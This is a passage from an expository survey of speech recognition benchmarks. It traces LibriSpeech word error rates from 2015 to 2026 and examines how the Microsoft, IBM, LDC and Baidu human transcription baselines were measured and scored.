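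Researchers still use the recordings and cite the results, though not always to compare WERs. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites Microsoft's parity result as background for a study of non-native speakers. *Where Words Begin and End* (October 2026) used 932 hand-marked Switchboard utterances to test how precisely software locates word boundaries. The best aligner placed 64.2% of the boundaries within 20 milliseconds of the hand-marked positions. Its average error was 36.5 milliseconds, nearly twice as large as on studio-style read speech, because a few boundaries were badly wrong.

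## Machine scores on LibriSpeech from 2015 to 2026

Between 2015 and 2026, the lowest published WER on LibriSpeech fell from 5.5% to about 1% on test-clean and from 14.0% to 2.2% on test-other. The best system in 2015 was trained on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. The best systems by 2026 were trained on far more audio, up to tens of millions of hours, and contain a large language model. A drop in WER between two systems can therefore come from a better method, more data or both.

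Many of the scores up to 2022 come from *WER are we?*, a list on the code-sharing site GitHub that is open to corrections from readers. Where LibriSpeech scores appear in pairs, the first is for test-clean and the second is for test-other.

### The first systems, and who first got below 12.69%

Panayotov and colleagues released the corpus with two recognisers of their own. The one with Gaussian mixtures had word error rates of 8.01%/22.49%, and the one with a deep network had 5.51%/13.97%.

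In December 2015, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, reported 5.33%/13.25%. They worked at the Chinese search company Baidu and trained an end-to-end network on 11,940 hours of speech, twelve times as much as LibriSpeech provides. At each time step, such a network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank". A program then merges repeated symbols and drops the blanks, so that the path "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". Many paths a lead to the same text y, and training raises their total probability given the sound x:

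$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a \,\to\, y} \; \prod_t p(a_t \mid x)$$

The method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), spares researchers from marking where each sound begins.

Training on twelve times as much speech lowered the WER by only 0.2 points on test-clean and 0.7 on test-other, probably partly because Baidu wanted a single recogniser that also handled noisy, accented and conversational speech, and didn't tune it to any of the test sets. But on Baidu's own development recordings, the WER fell from 29.2% after training on 120 hours to 13.8% after 1,200 and 8.5% after 12,000. Amodei and colleagues suspected that a general-purpose recogniser had little room left to improve on clean read speech unless someone adapted it to the material. The lowest WER on test-clean has since fallen by about four-fifths.

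Workers whom Baidu paid to transcribe the same recordings scored 5.83% on test-clean and 12.69% on test-other. The corpus's own deep network had already done better on test-clean. It is harder to say which machine first did better on test-other. In *Audio augmentation for speech recognition* (2015), Ko, Peddinti and colleagues trained on three copies of every recording, played at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times the original speed. *WER are we?* lists one score for this work, 12.51%, which is almost certainly for test-other, since it would be more than twice the 2015 baseline's error rate on test-clean.

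If so, a machine beat the 12.69% scored by Baidu's workers in September 2015, three months before Baidu published that figure. The margin was 0.18 points, or roughly 90 words, which is only a little more than one standard error even on the generous assumption that errors are independent. The list also gives Deep Speech 2 a score of 12.73% on test-other, lower than the 13.25% in the paper and perhaps from a later version. The machines of 2015 and Baidu's workers were therefore about level. The first clear machine win in the list came in April 2018, when the company Capio scored 3.19%/7.64% with a combination of several networks.

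### Hiding parts of the spectrogram

A year later, Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) at Google reached 5.8% on test-other with a single network and an external language model, and 6.8% without the language model. They kept the network's design mostly unchanged and altered its training examples with SpecAugment, the masking method that also helped IBM's 300-hour system on Switchboard.

The network receives speech as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and frequency bands along the other. For each training example, the program picks a random starting band and a random number of neighbouring bands, up to some maximum, and overwrites them with a constant value. It masks random spans of time in the same way, and slightly stretches or squeezes the time axis. The transcript is unchanged. If the bands that carry the hiss of an "s" are missing, the network has to infer the word from the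 neighbouring vowels or the rest of the sentence. The network is also never trained on exactly the same picture twice, which makes the training set much harder to memorise.

End-to-end networks seem to have needed data augmentation more than the older designs did. In September 2019, RWTH Aachen University reported two systems trained without it. The system with a separate acoustic model, built on a chain of states, scored 2.3% on test-clean and 5.0% on test-other, while the end-to-end system scored 2.8% and 9.3%. Park and colleagues' end-to-end network, trained with masking, had done much better on test-other than RWTH's end-to-end system, although the two differed in other ways too.

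*SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) reports 2.2%/5.2% for a version that adapts the masking to the length of the recording. This gain on audiobooks did not carry over to Google's own, more varied collection of speech, where the researchers found no adaptive scheme for masking time that beat the original.

### Convolution and attention in one network

The Conformer, which IBM later used in its last Switchboard record, brought the score to 1.9%/3.9% in May 2020. It puts convolution inside a transformer, the type of network that relies on self-attention. Both operations compute a new vector for each moment i from the vectors x around it, but they choose their neighbours differently. A convolution applies the same small set of weights everywhere:

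$$z_i = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} w_k \, x_{i+k}$$

This suits patterns that are short and look alike wherever they occur, such as the burst of a "t". Self-attention computes its weights afresh for each pair of moments, however far apart they are:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here q, k and v are three different linear transformations of x, and d is their length. A moment with a high weight contributes a lot to the result, so the model can use a clear word to help recognize an unclear one several seconds later. Each layer of the Conformer applies an ordinary network layer, self-attention, convolution and another ordinary network layer, in that order.

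Zeineldeen and colleagues, who had restricted their network to 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, also tried longer windows. Windows of about 4.8 seconds or longer gave results close to those with the whole recording, so attention across an entire minute would add little on this material.

The combination of convolution and self-attention explains only part of the Conformer's accuracy. ContextNet, released the same month, uses convolutions and a summary of the whole recording, without self-attention. It scored 1.9% on test-clean and 4.1% on test-other, where it made about 100 more word errors than the Conformer. Both systems used SpecAugment and an external language model. The Conformer nevertheless became the standard encoder.

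### Learning from audiobooks that nobody had transcribed

LibriVox contains far more speech than the 1,000 hours in LibriSpeech. From late 2019, research groups used a collection of about 60,000 hours of untranscribed LibriVox recordings in two ways.

In self-training, a recogniser trained on the 960 labelled hours, called the teacher, transcribes the unlabelled hours. The researchers discard the transcripts that look unreliable, then train a new recogniser, the student, on the human and machine transcripts together. The student can become more accurate than the teacher for two reasons. The teacher's errors are partly random, so they tend to cancel out over thousands of hours. The teacher also transcribes with an external language model, and the student learns some of that model's knowledge from the transcripts. In a fairly clean comparison from the list, a November 2019 paper reports that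 the WER of a convolution-and-transformer system fell from 2.3%/5.2% without the extra audio to 2.0%/4.1% with it.

In "noisy student" training, a teacher model transcribes the original recording, and a student model is trained to produce the same transcript from a masked copy, which is harder. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Google reached word error rates of 1.7%/3.4% this way in May 2020.

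The other way is pre-training, which needs no transcripts at all. In wav2vec 2.0, published by Facebook's researchers in June 2020, the network first turns the sound into a series of vectors and hides some stretches of it. At each hidden moment t, it has to pick out the true content q<sub>t</sub> from a set Q that also holds decoys taken from elsewhere in the recording. Training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q \in Q} \exp(\text{sim}(c_t, q)/\kappa)}$$

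where c<sub>t</sub> is what the network computes from the surroundings, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and κ is a constant. The network can do well at this only if it learns which sounds tend to follow which, and that is most of what it needs for recognition. The researchers then added an output layer and trained the whole on the 960 labelled hours, for a score of 1.8%/3.3%.

HuBERT (June 2021) replaced the decoys with labels. A clustering program sorts all slices of sound into groups, and the network predicts which group each hidden slice belongs to. HuBERT scored 1.8%/2.9%.

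Pre-training and self-training work well together. In October 2020, Google combined wav2vec 2.0-style pre-training of large Conformers with noisy student training and got error rates of 1.4% on test-clean and 2.6% on test-other. Its w2v-BERT of August 2021, which combined contrastive learning with masked prediction, reached 1.4%/2.5%. The list *WER are we?* omits both results, although its newest LibriSpeech entry is from May 2022. The best test-other score on the list is 2.9%.

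These results look more general than they are because the unlabelled hours came from the same volunteer project as the test recordings. The networks could therefore adapt to amateur readers, home microphones and nineteenth-century prose.

### Joining a speech encoder to a large language model

Most of the best scores of 2025 and 2026 belong to speech language models, in which a large language model writes the transcript. *FireRedAudio* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, describes a typical one. The sound arrives as 100 slices a second. An encoder, which started as a copy of the one in OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, turns them into 50 vectors a second. A small network called an adapter reduces these to 12.5 and converts them into the format in which the language model receives words. Ten seconds of speech become 125 vectors. The language model, which has 9 billion parameters, takes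 them in together with an instruction q to transcribe, and produces the text y piece by piece:

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_t p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, A(E(x)),\, q\big)$$

E stands for the encoder and A for the adapter. At the start of training, the adapter's output is meaningless and could undo some of the encoder's and language model's earlier training. Xiaohongshu's team therefore trained the adapter alone first, then the encoder with it, and the language model only after that.

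In the older systems, a recogniser proposed candidate transcripts and an external language model scored them. Here the language model generates the transcript itself, using what it has learned from text about names and about which of two homophones fits. That text may well include the books in LibriSpeech, which are in the public domain.

These systems still use masked prediction and self-training. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder trained in two stages on tens of millions of hours of audio. In the first stage, the encoder predicted codes for hidden slices of audio. The codes came from a fixed random formula, which is much simpler than clustering. In the second stage, it learned from transcripts produced by several other recognisers, including Whisper. The team then joined the encoder to a language model and trained on about 20 million more hours,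 followed by a million hours of better quality. To select the better recordings, they had another recogniser transcribe the audio again and dropped every recording on which the two transcripts differed by a WER of more than 30%. Late in training, they used reinforcement learning, in which the system tried several transcripts and received a reward for each. The main reward was 1 − WER, so the system trained directly on the measure that the benchmark uses.

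Adding a large language model did not immediately improve scores. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 2.1%/4.9% for SALMONN and 2.0%/4.2% for the first Qwen-Audio, two early speech models built on large language models. Both did worse on test-other than the Conformer, which was trained on 960 hours of speech. Size seems to help somewhat, as Llama 3 scored 3.4% on test-other with 8 billion parameters and 3.1% with 70 billion. Speech language models did not pass w2v-BERT's 2021 scores until 2025. Kimi-Audio scored 1.28%/2.42% that year, and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 1.22%/2.48% for Qwen3-Omni. These scores don't show how much the language model contributed, because the encoders and the training data changed at the same time.

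### The scores sorted by training data

| Date | System | Test-clean | Test-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| | *960 labelled hours and book text* | | |
| 2015 | Corpus baseline, Gaussian mixtures | 8.01 | 22.49 |
| 2015 | Corpus baseline, deep network | 5.51 | 13.97 |
| April 2018 | Capio, combined networks | 3.19 | 7.64 |
| April 2019 | SpecAugment | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| May 2020 | Conformer | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| May 2022 | Conformer transducer | 2.1 | 4.1 |
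| | *The same, plus about 60,000 unlabelled hours from LibriVox* | | |
| November 2019 | Transformer with self-training | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| May 2020 | Noisy student | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| June 2020 | wav2vec 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| October 2020 | Pre-training and noisy student | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| June 2021 | HuBERT | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| August 2021 | w2v-BERT | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| | *Larger collections, private or from the web* | | |
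| December 2015 | Deep Speech 2 | 5.33 | 13.25 |
| 2023 | Whisper-large-v3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | Seed-ASR | 1.58 | 2.84 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Omni | 1.22 | 2.48 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 1.11 | 2.23 |
| August 2026 | FireRedAudio | 0.67 | 2.91 |
| October 2026 | Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | 1.23 | 2.19 |

(WER in per cent.)

Most of the progress on test-other happened in the first group, where the WER fell from 13.97% to 3.9%, a factor of 3.6, without any extra speech data. The unlabelled audiobooks brought it down to 2.5%, another factor of 1.6. Web-scale data and large language models have so far reduced it by a further factor of 1.1. Networks and computing budgets grew throughout, so better ideas don't account for all of the first reduction. Errors in the reference transcripts may also be limiting the last one.

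Scores in the first group have moved little since 2020. The Conformer transducer of 2022 was meant to train more efficiently, and its score was close to the original Conformer's. In 2026, Zeineldeen and colleagues got 4.02% on test-other with a network and a language model of more than 400 million parameters each. They were studying language models, not trying to set a record, but their result suggests roughly what a competent laboratory gets from these materials.

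The book text counts as a resource too, and systems that do without it belong in a category of their own. SpecAugment's 6.8% on test-other is such a score, and the external language model took it to 5.8%. How much a better language model helps depends on the collection. A language model's perplexity is, roughly, the number of equally likely words among which it is choosing at each step. Zeineldeen and colleagues fitted

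$$\log(\text{WER}) = \alpha \, \log(\text{perplexity}) + \beta$$

and found α of about 0.25 on test-other for the better language models. Halving the perplexity then removes 16% of the errors, since 2<sup>−0.25</sup> is 0.84. On their collection of spontaneous Spanish speech α was 0.046, and halving the perplexity removes only 3%. They think the likely reason is that the extra Spanish text is only about 6 times as long as the transcripts, against 80 times for LibriSpeech. Few languages or trades have a library of that size to match their recordings, so some of the gains on LibriSpeech are hard to repeat elsewhere.

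A single "state of the art" curve combines all three groups. It starts with the corpus baseline, moves to Baidu's private recordings, and returns to the 960 hours with Capio and SpecAugment. The Conformer then beats a system that used 60,000 more hours of audio, before another such system beats it. Each change of group adds or removes a cause of progress that the curve doesn't show.

Leaderboard labels can also leave out unlabelled training data. Codesota's *LibriSpeech ASR Corpus*, a page that collects scores, lists wav2vec 2.0 at 1.8%/3.3% with the tag "960h", which counts the labelled hours but not the 60,000 unlabelled ones. The page's record curve for test-clean falls from 1.8% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023 and 1.6% in 2024. It omits Google's 1.4% from 2020 and a score of 1.11% in another table on the same page.

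### What a tenth of a point is worth

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus achieved that 1.11%. Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) confirms the score and reports 2.23% on test-other. Codesota also lists IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B at 1.33%. Other leaderboards list Cohere Transcribe at 1.25% on test-clean. Codesota lists it at 2.37%, which is probably its test-other score, but doesn't name the test set.

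The three test-clean scores differ by at most about 110 errors in roughly 50,000 words. Differences in scoring alone can change a result by nearly that much. Alibaba's teams have published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe: 1.39% on test-clean and 3.75% on test-other in 2025, and 1.58% and 3.87% in 2026. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* cautions that published scores may rest on different preparation and scoring, and it bases its own comparisons mainly on seven systems that Alibaba's team ran itself. Five of the seven scored between 1.23% and 1.68% on test-clean. The same five ranged from 2.19% to 3.87% on test-other, so the harder set still separates some of them.

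FireRedAudio has the lowest test-clean score, 0.67%, but it makes more than four times as many errors on test-other, while most strong systems make about twice as many. Its 2.91% on test-other is no better than HuBERT's score in 2021. Xiaohongshu's team doesn't explain the gap. Better recognition in general should have lowered the error rate on both sets, so the test-clean score is only weak evidence of a general improvement.

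In March 2021, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, suggested that LibriSpeech might be saturating and that the field might need harder tests. It also pointed to the shrinking gap between test-clean and test-other as a sign of more robust systems. The gap had shrunk from 8.5 percentage points for the 2015 baseline to 2.0 for the Conformer, but it shrank much less in relative terms, since the Conformer still made twice as many errors on test-other as on test-clean.

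Companies now print the LibriSpeech score as one row in a long table, and it does little to predict the other results. Between two generations of Alibaba's recogniser, the LibriSpeech scores barely changed, from 1.19%/2.24% to 1.23%/2.19%, while the average error rate on recordings in seven Asian languages fell from 22.5% to 15.1%. In Xiaohongshu's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro makes three times as many errors on test-clean as Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, but fewer on average across the 102 languages of the FLEURS test set.

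People who compare speech recognisers professionally have moved to collections of tests. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) uses many datasets on the principle that no single one is enough. By March 2026 it covered 86 models and 12 datasets, with the same text normalisation for all. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, describes the leaderboard as a response to the saturation of tests that use short English recordings. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that developers should report their main results on private test sets because models can adapt to the quirks of public ones.

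Academic researchers still use LibriSpeech daily, mostly as a fixed set-up in which they change one thing at a time. *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares test-other scores before and after a modification. The error rate fell from 3.49% to 3.41% with one language model, from 3.24% to 3.21% with another, and from 3.25% to 3.23% with a third. The last difference is about ten words. Paired comparisons like these can be sound, but the paper marks only the first difference as statistically significant.

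The set-up can also understate how much accuracy a change loses. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) describes a recogniser compressed to fit on a small, low-power chip. Its word error rate was 0.40 points higher than the released model's on test-clean, and 2.26 points higher on the American English part of FLEURS, which is also read speech.

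## Experiments that measured how accurately people transcribe

Far fewer groups have measured the accuracy of human transcribers than have built speech recognisers. The argument about parity on Hub5'00 depends on two human baselines, one from Microsoft and one from IBM. LibriSpeech has only one, from Baidu. Before 2016, researchers who wanted a human error rate for telephone conversation mostly quoted 4%, a figure not based on any published experiment.

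### The 4% figure and other early measurements

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compiled studies that had tested people and machines on the same or similar recordings. For Switchboard, he gave an error rate of 4% for humans and 43% for a strong recogniser of the time. He cited a "personal communication" from an A. Martin for the 4% figure. Two decades later, Xiong and colleagues called the figure's actual source "ephemeral".

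Lippmann reports an average error rate of 4% for transcripts typed by court reporters and temporary staff. Linguists and speech scientists checked more than 14,000 words of these transcripts. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, inspected the waveform, and voted on passages that were faint or fast. The figure therefore describes ordinary paid work scored against a very careful reference. Lippmann gives no scoring rules and doesn't say how much the error rate varied between transcribers. The calls came from the original Switchboard collection, not from Hub5'00.

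Other checks of Switchboard transcripts produced different error rates. ISIP (1998), which was correcting the transcripts at Mississippi State, put the WER of the released version at 8%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared the finished corrections with an older, partly corrected version over 1.3 million words and found a 5% difference. Some of the differences are stylistic. Under the Mississippi State guidelines, transcribers were to write "gonna" where a speaker said it and include every word a speaker broke off, and Zayats and colleagues excluded some of these differences from their count. ISIP's own correctors, who started from an existing transcript and knew the rules, averaged 2.6% on fairly clean utterances, and the best got below 0.5%. ISIP warned that even these figures vary "dramatically" with the scoring convention.

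Lippmann's other comparisons mostly rest on published listening tests.

| Speech | People | Machine | Who listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.009 | 0.72 | Three people |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6 | 5 | Eight people |
| Queries to a naval database | 0.1 | 3.6 | One person |
| News sentences, good microphones | 0.4 | 6.6 | Majority vote of three |
| News sentences, US and British readers | 2.6 | 12.6 | Average of 20 native speakers |
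| Switchboard | 4 | 43 | Ordinary transcribers |

(Error rates in per cent.)

Some of these human figures rest on weak evidence. The three listeners in the digit experiment heard only the 70 recordings that somebody had misheard in a degraded version. The database figure comes from three errors by one listener. People heard the letters in rapid sequence, while the machine received them one at a time, so that comparison is unfair to the people.

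Lippmann also looked at speech with almost no helpful context. Listeners heard sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" and got 2% of the inserted words wrong. On different material, a recogniser that had to treat all 1,000 words in its vocabulary as equally likely got 17% wrong. People's advantage in the 1990s therefore came partly from hearing the sounds better, not only from using context to guess words.

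The results on the news sentences show how much a human error rate depends on procedure. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*, Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues had 15 college-educated adults transcribe 600 recordings, with three listeners for each recording. They had no training as transcribers and no reward for accuracy.

| | Average listener | Majority vote of three |
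|---|---|---|
| As typed | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| After spelling corrections | 1.6 | 0.4 |

(WER in per cent.)

The listeners' error rate was 2.2% as typed and 0.4% after the researchers combined three listeners' transcripts by vote. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute a large share of the errors to inattention, and the vote removes most of those. In the rare cases where all three listeners disagreed, the researchers used the version closest to the correct transcript, an advantage that no machine was given. Error rates also varied among the three groups of listeners, from 1.4% to 2.8% as typed, although all three groups covered the same material.

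None of this changed the conclusion in the 1990s. With a good microphone, the best recogniser had a WER of 6.6%, three times the highest figure in that small table. Procedure could decide the result only once machines' error rates were within a percentage point of people's.

### How often two careful transcribers disagree

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes Switchboard, had its staff transcribe 36 Fisher calls from the 2003 evaluation a second time and compared the results. *What is Quality?* (Cieri, 2006) gives the disagreement as 4.1% or 4.5%. *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) describes the Consortium's methods in full, and most researchers cite the figures from that paper.

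The "4.1 to 4.5%" in Cieri's table comes from scoring one pair of transcripts in both directions, though people often read it as a range across transcribers. Swapping which transcript is the reference turns insertions into deletions and changes the word total. It presumably also changes which optional words can be left out without counting as errors, since that rule depends only on the reference.

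The Consortium drafted each careful transcript verbatim, checked it, and had a lead annotator do a final check. Cieri estimates that careful transcription takes 35 to 50 hours of work per hour of speech.

A rate of disagreement is not an error rate. Suppose that one transcriber gets a share *a* of the words wrong and the other a share *b*. If errors are rare and seldom fall on the same word, the two texts differ on a share

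$$d \approx a + b$$

of the words. Two equally good transcribers who disagree on 4.3% would each be wrong on roughly 2.2%. The same formula applies whenever someone scores a person against a reference transcript, because the reference also has a human author. A baseline of 5% may therefore mean that the transcriber misheard 3% of the words and the reference is wrong on another 2%. A recogniser's WER contains the same extra amount, so the order of the two scores usually survives, but the ratio between them shrinks.

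According to Zayats and colleagues, Glenn's team classed 95% of the discrepancies between careful transcripts as judgement calls, mostly over contractions, rapid or difficult speech, and disfluencies. Cieri reports that leaving out word fragments and filled pauses lowers the human error rate by 1.5 points. Scoring against five independent transcripts instead of one lowers it by 2.3 points.

For quick transcription, researchers cite 9.6% from Glenn and colleagues. Cieri's slides from four years earlier give only 6.2–6.5%, about the same as the 6.3–6.6% for a commercial firm, WordWave. The figures probably differ because Cieri compared quick transcripts with careful ones, whereas the 9.6% compares quick transcripts with each other. By the formula, if careful transcribers get 2.2% of the words wrong, quick ones get about 4.2% wrong, and two quick ones would disagree on about 8.4%, which is fairly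 close to 9.6%.

DARPA, which funded much of this work, had set its speech programme a target error rate of 5.6% for 2007. A recogniser that met this target would have matched the careful transcripts more closely than WordWave did. Cieri took this as a reason to improve human transcription, since errors in a reference transcript lower the score of any system near human level.

### Microsoft slips the test into a vendor's weekly work

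In 2016, a commercial vendor was already transcribing dozens of hours of recordings for Microsoft every week. One person typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the text. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the Hub5'00 recordings to the batch "without further comment", so that the professionals would follow their normal routine and take no extra care.

The transcribers received the same short segments as the recogniser, each from one side of a call. The two voices never overlapped, which made transcription easier in some ways, but the transcribers couldn't hear the other speaker's words, which often make clear what a mumbled reply must have been. Under NIST's scoring protocol, the vendor's transcripts had a WER of 5.9% on the Switchboard part and 11.3% on the CallHome part.

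The vendor's staff did not follow the conventions of NIST's reference transcripts, so the researchers had to adapt the text before scoring. Stolcke and Droppo, who were on the team, explain in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that this was done partly by trial and error against the references, which they call "cheating" for the benefit of the humans.

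Scoring rules of this kind can change the error rate by more than a percentage point. When Mansfield and colleagues rescored the vendor's transcripts, the human error rate rose to 7.0%/14.0%. (They list the earlier human error rate on the Switchboard part as 6.2%, which matches Stolcke and Droppo's average over speakers, where each speaker counts equally however much they say. Over all words together, it was 5.9%.) The machine's error rate on the Switchboard part also rose, so human and machine remained nearly tied there. But if a human figure comes from one laboratory and a machine figure from another, a difference in scoring rules alone can create or remove parity.

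Stolcke and Droppo also found that the vendor's error rate on the Switchboard part had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across speakers, which gives a standard error of 0.54 points. The 5.9% figure is therefore accurate to within about one point as an estimate for calls of this kind.

### IBM hires transcribers for the purpose

The 5.9% figure seemed rather high to IBM's researchers compared with Lippmann's 4%, so they arranged their own measurement with Appen, the company that normally transcribed speech for them. Saon and colleagues describe a much more deliberate procedure. Appen chose four native speakers of US English for the quality of their past work and familiarised them with the Linguistic Data Consortium's guidelines on matters such as contractions, partial words and spelled abbreviations. Three of them independently transcribed all the recordings, and the fourth, a senior transcriber,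 then checked each of the three transcripts.

Transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on the first pass for each hour of speech, listening to everything three or four times. Checking took another 1.7 to 2 hours, with one or two more listens.

| Transcript | Switchboard part | CallHome part |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1, first pass | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Transcriber 1, checked | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Transcriber 2, first pass | 5.3 | 6.9 |
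| Transcriber 2, checked | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Transcriber 3, first pass | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Transcriber 3, checked | 5.2 | 7.6 |

(WER in per cent.)

IBM used Transcriber 2's checked transcripts as its human baseline, with word error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Both results surprised the team. They had expected to get closer to 4% on Switchboard but could not, and they had expected a rate much closer to Microsoft's 11.3% on CallHome.

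### Crowd workers and audiobooks

The LibriSpeech baseline is the weakest of the three. In 2015, Baidu paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to transcribe clips of about five seconds. Most workers lived in the United States. They could replay clips as often as they liked and spent an average of 27 seconds on each, or about 5.4 hours per hour of speech. Two people transcribed each clip, and Baidu kept the version closer to the reference. The word error rate was 5.83% on test-clean and 12.69% on test-other.

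Keeping the better of two versions, clip by clip, is a generous way to score people. A rough calculation gives the size of the favour. Five seconds of audiobook contain about 14 words, so 5.83% amounts to 0.8 errors per clip. If the number of errors X follows a Poisson distribution and the two workers err independently, the better version has on average

$$E[\min(X_1, X_2)] = \sum_{k \ge 1} P(X \ge k)^2$$

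errors. This comes to 0.8 when each worker averages about 1.5 errors, which is a WER of about 10%. The true figure for a single worker was probably lower than that, because two people tend to stumble over the same difficult clip.

Even with this help, the workers did poorly by the standards of earlier listening tests. Baidu also gave them two test sets of read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and their word error rates were 5.03% and 8.08%. Deshmukh and colleagues' untrained volunteers had averaged 2.1% on other sentences from the same newspaper, three-quarters of them with added car noise, and 0.9% after spelling corrections. The volunteers' sentences had a restricted vocabulary and may have been easier, but a two- to fourfold difference is large. The volunteers also wore closed headphones and spent several hours on the task, while the crowd workers were paid to transcribe isolated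 snippets of speech.

People transcribing audiobooks also have to spell the names of characters and places from old novels, and they can misspell a name even when they hear it perfectly.

No later measurement of human accuracy on test-clean or test-other appears to have replaced Baidu's. The machine whose WER fell below 5.83% in 2015 did better than hurried crowd workers. Attentive listeners might have a WER of around 1 or 2% on test-clean, but this is a guess that assumes they would do as well as they once did on newspaper sentences.

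### Where the gap between Microsoft and IBM comes from

IBM's baseline is lower than Microsoft's by 0.8 points on the Switchboard part and 4.5 points on the CallHome part. Stolcke and Droppo list how IBM's experiment differed. The vendor, Appen, knew about the test and took an active part, picking and briefing the transcribers. By Stolcke and Droppo's count, the transcribers made 12 to 18 listening passes in all. IBM chose the best of the three transcribers by their scores on the test itself.

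The 12 to 18 passes matter less than they seem to, because they are a total over three separate transcripts that IBM never merged. Each transcript had only four to six listens. Choosing the best transcriber also made little difference. The three checked transcripts average 5.3% on the Switchboard part and 7.4% on the CallHome part, so the choice lowered the error rates by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The two experiments' results overlap on the Switchboard part. Transcriber 1's first pass had an error rate of 6.1%, worse than the vendor's 5.9%. The gap between the experiments there is about what one would expect from different people, slightly different scoring and some extra care on IBM's side.

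CallHome needs a different explanation, because the worst of the six transcripts, at 8.7%, is still far below 11.3%. Stolcke and Droppo suspect that the difference arose because Appen's transcribers had access to the whole conversation. Their source for this is again a personal communication. Relatives on the telephone mention people and events that a stranger doesn't know, and a transcriber who has heard the previous five minutes can get used to the voices and names.

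IBM's team points to omitted words as a source of the gap between the two human error rates. On the CallHome part, Microsoft's vendor left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. The ten words each omitted most often account for 444 omissions by Microsoft's vendor and 135 by IBM's transcriber. The difference of 309 is 1.4% of the words in the reference transcript, or nearly a third of the gap.

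The two explanations are compatible. Speakers often swallow short words, and a person who hears an isolated fragment has little context for working out what they were. The transcribers' instructions may also have contributed. A transcriber who normally produces readable text for paying clients has reason to tidy up "I, I, and I", whereas Appen's staff studied the guidelines used to make the reference transcripts. To separate these causes, the same people would have to transcribe CallHome once in fragments and once in full, and nobody has run that experiment.

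Spelling adds a little noise to both IBM's and Microsoft's measurements. In one CallHome conversation about someone called Bentsy, IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times, and Microsoft's vendor wrote "Bensi" seven times. An extra normalisation rule would have allowed "Bensi", which sounds right.

| Baseline | Test set | Effort | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Data Consortium, careful | 36 Fisher calls | 35–50 hours per hour of speech | 4.1–4.5 (disagreement) |
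| IBM and Appen, best of three | Hub5'00 | 14–16 hours per transcript | 5.1 / 6.8 |
| Microsoft's vendor | Hub5'00 | Ordinary two-pass work | 5.9 / 11.3 |
| Baidu's crowd workers, better of two | LibriSpeech | 5.4 hours per worker | 5.83 / 12.69 |

(WER in per cent. Pairs give the Switchboard part and the CallHome part, or test-clean and test-other.)

### A working professional or the best that people can do

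Microsoft's and IBM's researchers agree on most of these facts. They differ over which human a machine should have to match.

Microsoft wanted a benchmark for what Stolcke and Droppo call "industry-standard" production, meaning the text a company gets when it pays a vendor to transcribe large volumes. A business needs this comparison when deciding whether to replace the vendor with software. IBM wanted to know how low the human error rate can go, and offered its result of 5.1% on the Switchboard part and 6.8% on the CallHome part as a harder goal for the field. The error rate of its own 2017 recogniser was 0.4 percentage points higher on Switchboard and 3.5 points higher on CallHome, where Saon and colleagues called parity "a distant dream".

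"The best that people can do" has no natural limit. Stolcke and Droppo note that one could hire more transcribers, or let them confer until they agree, and they ask how much human effort should count. The listening tests of the 1990s suggest that extra effort would help a great deal, since a vote among three people removed more than half of the errors. With enough effort, however, the measurement becomes circular, because careful people following a rulebook also produced the reference transcript, and a large enough panel with the same rulebook would reproduce much of it. Stolcke and Droppo add that shared rules for ambiguous passages improve agreement without showing that anyone understood the speech better.

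Microsoft's standard has its own flaw, because it compares an exceptional machine with routine human work. The recogniser had learned a good deal from its training calls about the conventions for spelling and half-words in such transcripts, while the vendor's staff got no instructions. Adjusting the normalisation in the staff's favour made up for part of this, but it cannot restore a word that someone left out.

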